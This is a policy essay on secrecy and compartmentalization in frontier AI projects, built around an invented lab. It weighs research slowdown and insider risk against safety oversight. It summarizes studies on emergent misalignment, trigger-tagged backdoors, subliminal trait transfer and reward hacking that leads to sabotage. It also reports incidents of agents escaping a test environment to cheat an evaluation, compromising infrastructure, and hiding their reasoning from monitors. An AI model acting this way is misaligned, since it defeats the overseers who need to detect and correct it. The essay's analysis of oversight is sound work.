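Parts of AI research have already sped up in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents were much better at some jobs than others. They failed at about three quarters of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Some researchers nevertheless used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

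People still often have to step in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in earlier OpenAI figures, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In a compartmentalized project, the person who steps in might not have access to the answer either.

Checking on training runs, which OpenAI's agents did so well, is also awkward to confine to one compartment. In a case like PaLM's, an agent that can read only ALPINE's files may notice that the error has jumped but can't look at the batch of data that triggered the jump.

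A confined agent can also waste more than a confined person. If SUMMIT has 200 agents that can't see that ALPINE has already ruled out an idea, they can test many versions of it overnight on chips another team needs.

An agent that can read every compartment avoids this waste but, like a shared coding assistant, becomes an accidental integrator. As a compromise, FrontierOrg could start a fresh agent for each question, let it read the relevant ALPINE files, pass its answer to Dr. Chen after a check, and then delete its working memory, which is impossible with a person. The lab would have to keep those files out of its training data, and someone would still have to judge whether the answer revealed too much. But no employee would learn ALPINE's recipe while helping SUMMIT and later take it to a rival.

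Compartments would also have to be secure against AI agents, because weak barriers can slow research too. Help Net Security reports that on July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

A sponsor might respond by banning the newest models from sensitive compartments. *Implications of the AI security gap* lists such limits among the drawbacks of strict security and predicts that they will matter more once models perform as well as researchers. In the example above, experiments still take 5.9 days each in a compartment that bans agents, compared with an average of 1.9 days in one that admits them. The ban would therefore slow research far more than the waiting does. Running a separate copy of the model inside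 each compartment would avoid both the ban and a shared agent, but would give the project more copies of the weights to guard.

### When the delay is worth it

Secret projects can be quick, as the F-117 and Los Alamos were. In both cases, one organization did the central design work, and the strongest barriers were around it rather than inside it.

FrontierOrg could copy this by putting the people who ask each other the most questions into the same compartment. If that reduced the share of experiments needing an outside answer from 30 to 10 percent, the loss of research speed with one-day experiments would fall from 47 to 23 percent. But each member of the larger compartment would have more information to betray.

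A slower lab can also end up further ahead if its rivals had been stealing its secrets, as Aschenbrenner argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, one of his 2024 essays. Suppose FrontierOrg makes 12 months of progress a year without compartments, but a rival steals all of it and keeps level. Without theft, the rival would make 9 months of progress. If compartments stop the theft but slow FrontierOrg by 15 percent, it makes 10.2 months of progress and gains a lead of 1.2 months a year. If they slow it by 47 percent, it makes only about 6.4 months of progress and falls behind the rival.

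The argument for secrecy thus depends on the size of the slowdown, but published estimates of it are sparse. Aschenbrenner's figure of 90 percent speed was part of an argument, not a measurement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights does, but they give no figure. The Apollo researcher, who also gives no figure, thinks many people in AI strongly underestimate the slowdown but still considers it a small sacrifice for protecting a technology that could do extreme harm.

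*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the most detailed forecast of how a leading lab might restrict access to its research. Dean wrote it for *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race between an American and a Chinese company. The number of employees with broad access to the American company's latest secrets falls from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 300 by April 2027 and 100 by December 2027. The company can exclude so many people because AI has taken over most of the research. AI multiplies the company's rate of progress by 2 at the start of 2027 and by 1,000 at the end, so any time lost to compartments is too small to notice in the total.

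Dean forecasts that in December 2027, sabotage by the other side will slow the American company by 5 percent and the Chinese one by 40 percent. These figures don't include delays from a company's own security. In his scenario, strict compartments and isolated networks keep the Chinese project from losing even more. A sponsor should subtract the time this saves from the time lost to compartments, though that saving would be just as hard to measure.

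The shorter list may still include a spy. In a ten-person poll that Dean cites, participants estimated a 51 percent chance that 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after careful selection. If each researcher posed the same independent risk, cutting the list to 100 would reduce that chance only to about 30 percent.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* points out that a lab that takes on all these burdens alone gives its competitors an advantage. A sponsor could impose the same rules on every American lab, but not on foreign ones. Nevo would rather have the government develop the tools for the highest level of security now and leave open when to use them. That work couldn't wait until labs needed the security. In another poll Dean cites, 15 of 27 participants at a security workshop doubted that even a budget of more than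 $100 billion could bring a whole frontier project up to that level within six months.

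## What safety oversight needs to see

Compartmentalization can leave nobody in a position to notice a danger. A sponsor can't fix this by waiting longer, as it can with slow research. At Oak Ridge, compartments kept the people handling uranium solutions from learning that water made an accidental chain reaction more likely.

Suppose a sponsor tries to avoid this at FrontierOrg by having one reviewer check SUMMIT's data and another check ALPINE's code. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that the finished model could still be dangerous even if both reviewers approved what they saw.

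### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On the eight questions they used most, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans and dangerous suggestions to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 percent.

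A copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code for the same requests behaved normally, so the extra programming practice didn't cause the bad behavior. The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for security holes for a good reason, such as teaching a class. That copy behaved normally too. A reviewer who saw only the assistant's half of each exchange couldn't have told the harmful training set from the harmless one.

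A reviewer with both halves would probably have found the security holes. He would have expected the model to write bad code, but not to produce text in favor of enslaving people.

Testing the finished model could miss the problem as well. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular tag. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the tag was present and less than 0.1 percent of the time when it was absent. An evaluator would have to guess the tag or get it from someone who had handled the training data.

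The effect was weaker in some other models, including an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues got rates of up to 40 percent by training Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The training had this effect even on a model with half a billion weights.

Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in misaligned models that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model's answers worse, and suppressing it made them better. In some runs the pattern grew before the model's answers were bad enough for ordinary tests to catch, so someone with access to the weights could have detected the problem earlier. A few hundred good examples were usually enough to repair the damage.

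Anthropic found a similar effect in training tasks like those it uses for its own products. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues described a model that learned to cheat on programming tests after training on text about how to do so, and then began to misbehave on other tasks. When they asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the other misbehavior, although the model still cheated. In a divided project, one performer might write those instructions and another the scoring software, and neither would see why the combination mattered.

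### Owls in the numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes the other experiment, in which the data looked harmless even to people who were searching it for problems.

Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. Software discarded any answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it in 50 ways to name its favorite animal. It chose the owl 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent afterwards. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

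They repeated the experiment with a teacher they had made misaligned by training it on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of the open questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students in the control groups. When the researchers asked AI models to find the hidden trait in the data, the models couldn't do so reliably.

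An invented model with a single weight, *w*, helps explain how this can happen. Its liking for owls is 2*w*, and the number it writes is 3*w*. Teacher and student both start with *w* = 1, so each has a liking for owls of 2 and writes 3. Training the teacher to like owls raises its weight to 2, so its liking for owls rises to 4 and it writes 6. The student trains only on the number, but to write 6 it has to raise its weight to 2, which also raises its liking for owls to 4. A student with separate weights for owls and numbers could learn to write 6 without changing its liking for owls.

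Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if two models start with the same weights, a single small training step in which the student imitates the teacher on any subject moves the student toward the teacher. Consistent with this, the experiments found that numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preferences to other copies of the same model but not to a Qwen model or the larger GPT-4.1 mini.

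Simon Schrodi and colleagues found later in 2025 that the effect depended on a small share of the tokens, those where teachers with different preferences would have differed. Leaving these tokens out of the training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too. The effect therefore looks fragile, at least for simple preferences, but a project would have to know to take these precautions.

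A divided project could easily let a fault spread from one model to another, because its performers may all start from copies of the sponsor's base model. If one firm's copy goes wrong and then writes practice problems for the others, a reviewer could read every problem and find nothing. The reviewer would need to know which model wrote them. A record of where data came from, which DARPA wants researchers to develop, would help more than another reviewer.

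### The evaluator's list

Outside evaluators used to get the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons this is too late. A model can do harm while the lab is using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the lab's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Models can also recognize a test and behave differently.

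Apollo Research uses the example of the Hugging Face incident, which became public in July 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. They had passed notes to one another for months beforehand, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag the agents' activity. An evaluator who saw only the version for sale, with its safeguards on, would have learned little of this.

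The table shows what an evaluator would need in order to investigate such a case, and who would hold it in a strictly divided project.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Warning signs inside the model that its answers don't show | The training team or the firm running the model |
| Training history | Which data, tasks and rewards caused a behavior, and which model wrote the data | Data vendors, SUMMIT and the post-training team |
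| Earlier and internal versions | Problems that appeared before release or that later training hid | ALPINE and the teams using the model |
| Raw reasoning and activity logs | What the model did when nobody was testing it | Whoever operates each copy |
| Incident records | Near misses and how managers responded | Security staff at each firm |
| Staff to question | Doubts that nobody wrote down | Every compartment |

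None of these is enough alone. Reasoning traces have been one of the best ways to catch a model cheating. But *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who said that some advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the AI tools investigators used on the agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

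An evaluator with everything in the table would have the model and a large part of its recipe, which is most of what a thief wants.

### Who may look and who may publish

Labs have begun to give evaluators more of this access. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from some removals it marks, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

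After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders more access and editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people who said that both companies had sought significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two labs at once. Another source said that what a lab considers important intellectual property can overlap with the evidence about a model's risks.

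Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted strict control over outside evaluators' reports until at least October 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removed only secret details and let evaluators disclose when the cuts were large.

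On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic can require narrow redactions.

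Three weeks later, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was cutting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, although some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what had been cut.

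The earlier report had lost much less, perhaps because of its subject. An evaluator can often explain that a model deceived someone without revealing how the lab trained it, but the best evidence that AI is speeding up a lab's research may be the research itself.

METR's access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report still made a difference. METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had much less reason to question the company's account.

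OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to публicly explain the limits of its access an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

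Critics thought this fell short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to talk to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

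OpenAI's assessors are working under something close to a need-to-know rule. This protects secrets, but it requires the company to decide in advance which employees might know about a problem. Von Arx argued that employees tell outsiders about things the outsiders hadn't thought to ask about.

### When staff talk to evaluators

Suppose a FrontierOrg safety researcher warns an evaluator about a worrying training run and describes part of ALPINE's recipe to explain her concern. FrontierOrg fires her for breaking its secrecy rules. She argues that the evaluator couldn't have understood the danger without that detail.

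Both sides could have a point, since the recipe was a real secret and the evaluator needed the warning. But her colleagues would notice that she had lost her job. A researcher who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed can avoid the risk by not talking to evaluators at all.

This would be harder to manage in a project with a dozen performers. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, contractors' staff should report concerns to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. That makes sense for a complaint about a supplier's office, but it would be a poor rule for a data vendor's employee who thinks her own firm has sent the sponsor dangerous training data.

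### A secret standard

Outsiders know even less about the government's own evaluation scheme. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, called for a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. Any model above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers to let it examine the model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers had criticized the administration's approach as ad hoc.

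The White House still hadn't published its framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that it was unclear which models it covered or even who had access to it.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass, and a list of what the government considers dangerous might help attackers. But the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessment to research centers that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers don't depend on AI companies for money, whereas Anthropic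 is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

### Few eyes or many

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the general case against secrecy in his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argued that if a company builds its most powerful models in secret, only its own small group of safety researchers can study them. These researchers tend to think alike and work under pressure from managers in a race, and thousands of outside scientists who might have spotted a mistake can't check the work. Secrecy also makes it easier for a few people to use the models to gain power. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) also describes companies' private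 internal development as a serious threat to society.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that even well-informed evaluators can't yet replace public scrutiny. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator who calls a model safe is therefore asking people to trust a judgment. Other scientists would have to see the evidence to develop better standards.

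Advocates of secrecy can argue that publishing a model's training history helps thieves as much as scientists. A spy can copy a training recipe without knowing whether it is safe, so he needs to understand much less than a reviewer does. If a less careful rival gets the recipe, the world might be worse off than if a small group of reviewers had missed a flaw.

To illustrate the choice with an invented example, suppose a flaw is visible only to people who can see every compartment, and each of them has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing it. For the risk of spies, use the poll figure from Dean's forecast (51 percent for 200 researchers) and again assume that each person's risk is equal and independent.

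| People who see everything | At least one notices the flaw | At least one is a spy or coerced |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | 30% |

If 1,000 people each see only one part of the work, none of them will notice a flaw that is visible only when the parts are seen together, however careful they are. The first few people given a complete view therefore add the most safety relative to the added risk. The gain would be smaller in practice, because colleagues with the same training and the same boss tend to overlook the same things.

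### Inspectors for every compartment

A compromise is to give a small group of inspectors access to every compartment and the power to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government AGI project includes many elements of this arrangement. The project's board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership. Staff would have to present evidence that it was safe to proceed before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use, and before the model got any new permissions. The board could approve each step only by a supermajority.

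Some dangers would require action before a meeting could be held. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting even junior technical staff halt a training run, as workers can halt a Toyota production line, but requiring senior approval to keep it stopped. She concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power, so an alternative is to let staff request a pause that someone must review quickly. Urgent warnings could use a system like CRITIC, which sends intelligence alerts to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

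Staff also need a safe way to disagree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends technical objections to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative who argues the case so that the objector can stay anonymous. This might not work in a five-person compartment, where everyone would know who had objected. Inspectors could protect people better by interviewing all five regularly, so that a private conversation with an inspector wouldn't look like a complaint.

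Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. A federal law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which may be hard to prove before a model has hurt anyone. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. In a secret project, the law would also have to make clear that reporting a concern to a cleared inspector is never a security violation.

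The inspectors' independence would depend partly on who hired them. If they reported to the project's director, they could have good reasons to prefer optimistic figures, as the managers of the Navy's A-12 did. Congress could set their budget and fixed terms in law, and they could report to the few members briefed on the project. Inspectors who spent years on the project might still come to want it to succeed. Replacing them often would help, but if a team of ten turned over completely every year, 50 people would know the secrets after five years.

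Such a team is also an obvious target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. It now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy who got into its discussions might learn about two leading labs, even if no evaluator worked at both.

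The sponsor can limit what inspectors take away. Inspectors could test the weights through software that never gives them a copy, read training records only on site, and search for links between compartments with an AI agent whose memory the sponsor deletes afterwards. They would still remember parts of the recipe, but a rule that kept them from learning any of it would also keep them from finding the kind of problem that Betley and colleagues found.

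The public would have to take much of the inspectors' work on trust. METR's reports on Anthropic suggest a partial solution, in which inspectors publish their conclusions and describe the evidence they had to leave out. People could then at least see when a reassuring conclusion was based mostly on undisclosed evidence.
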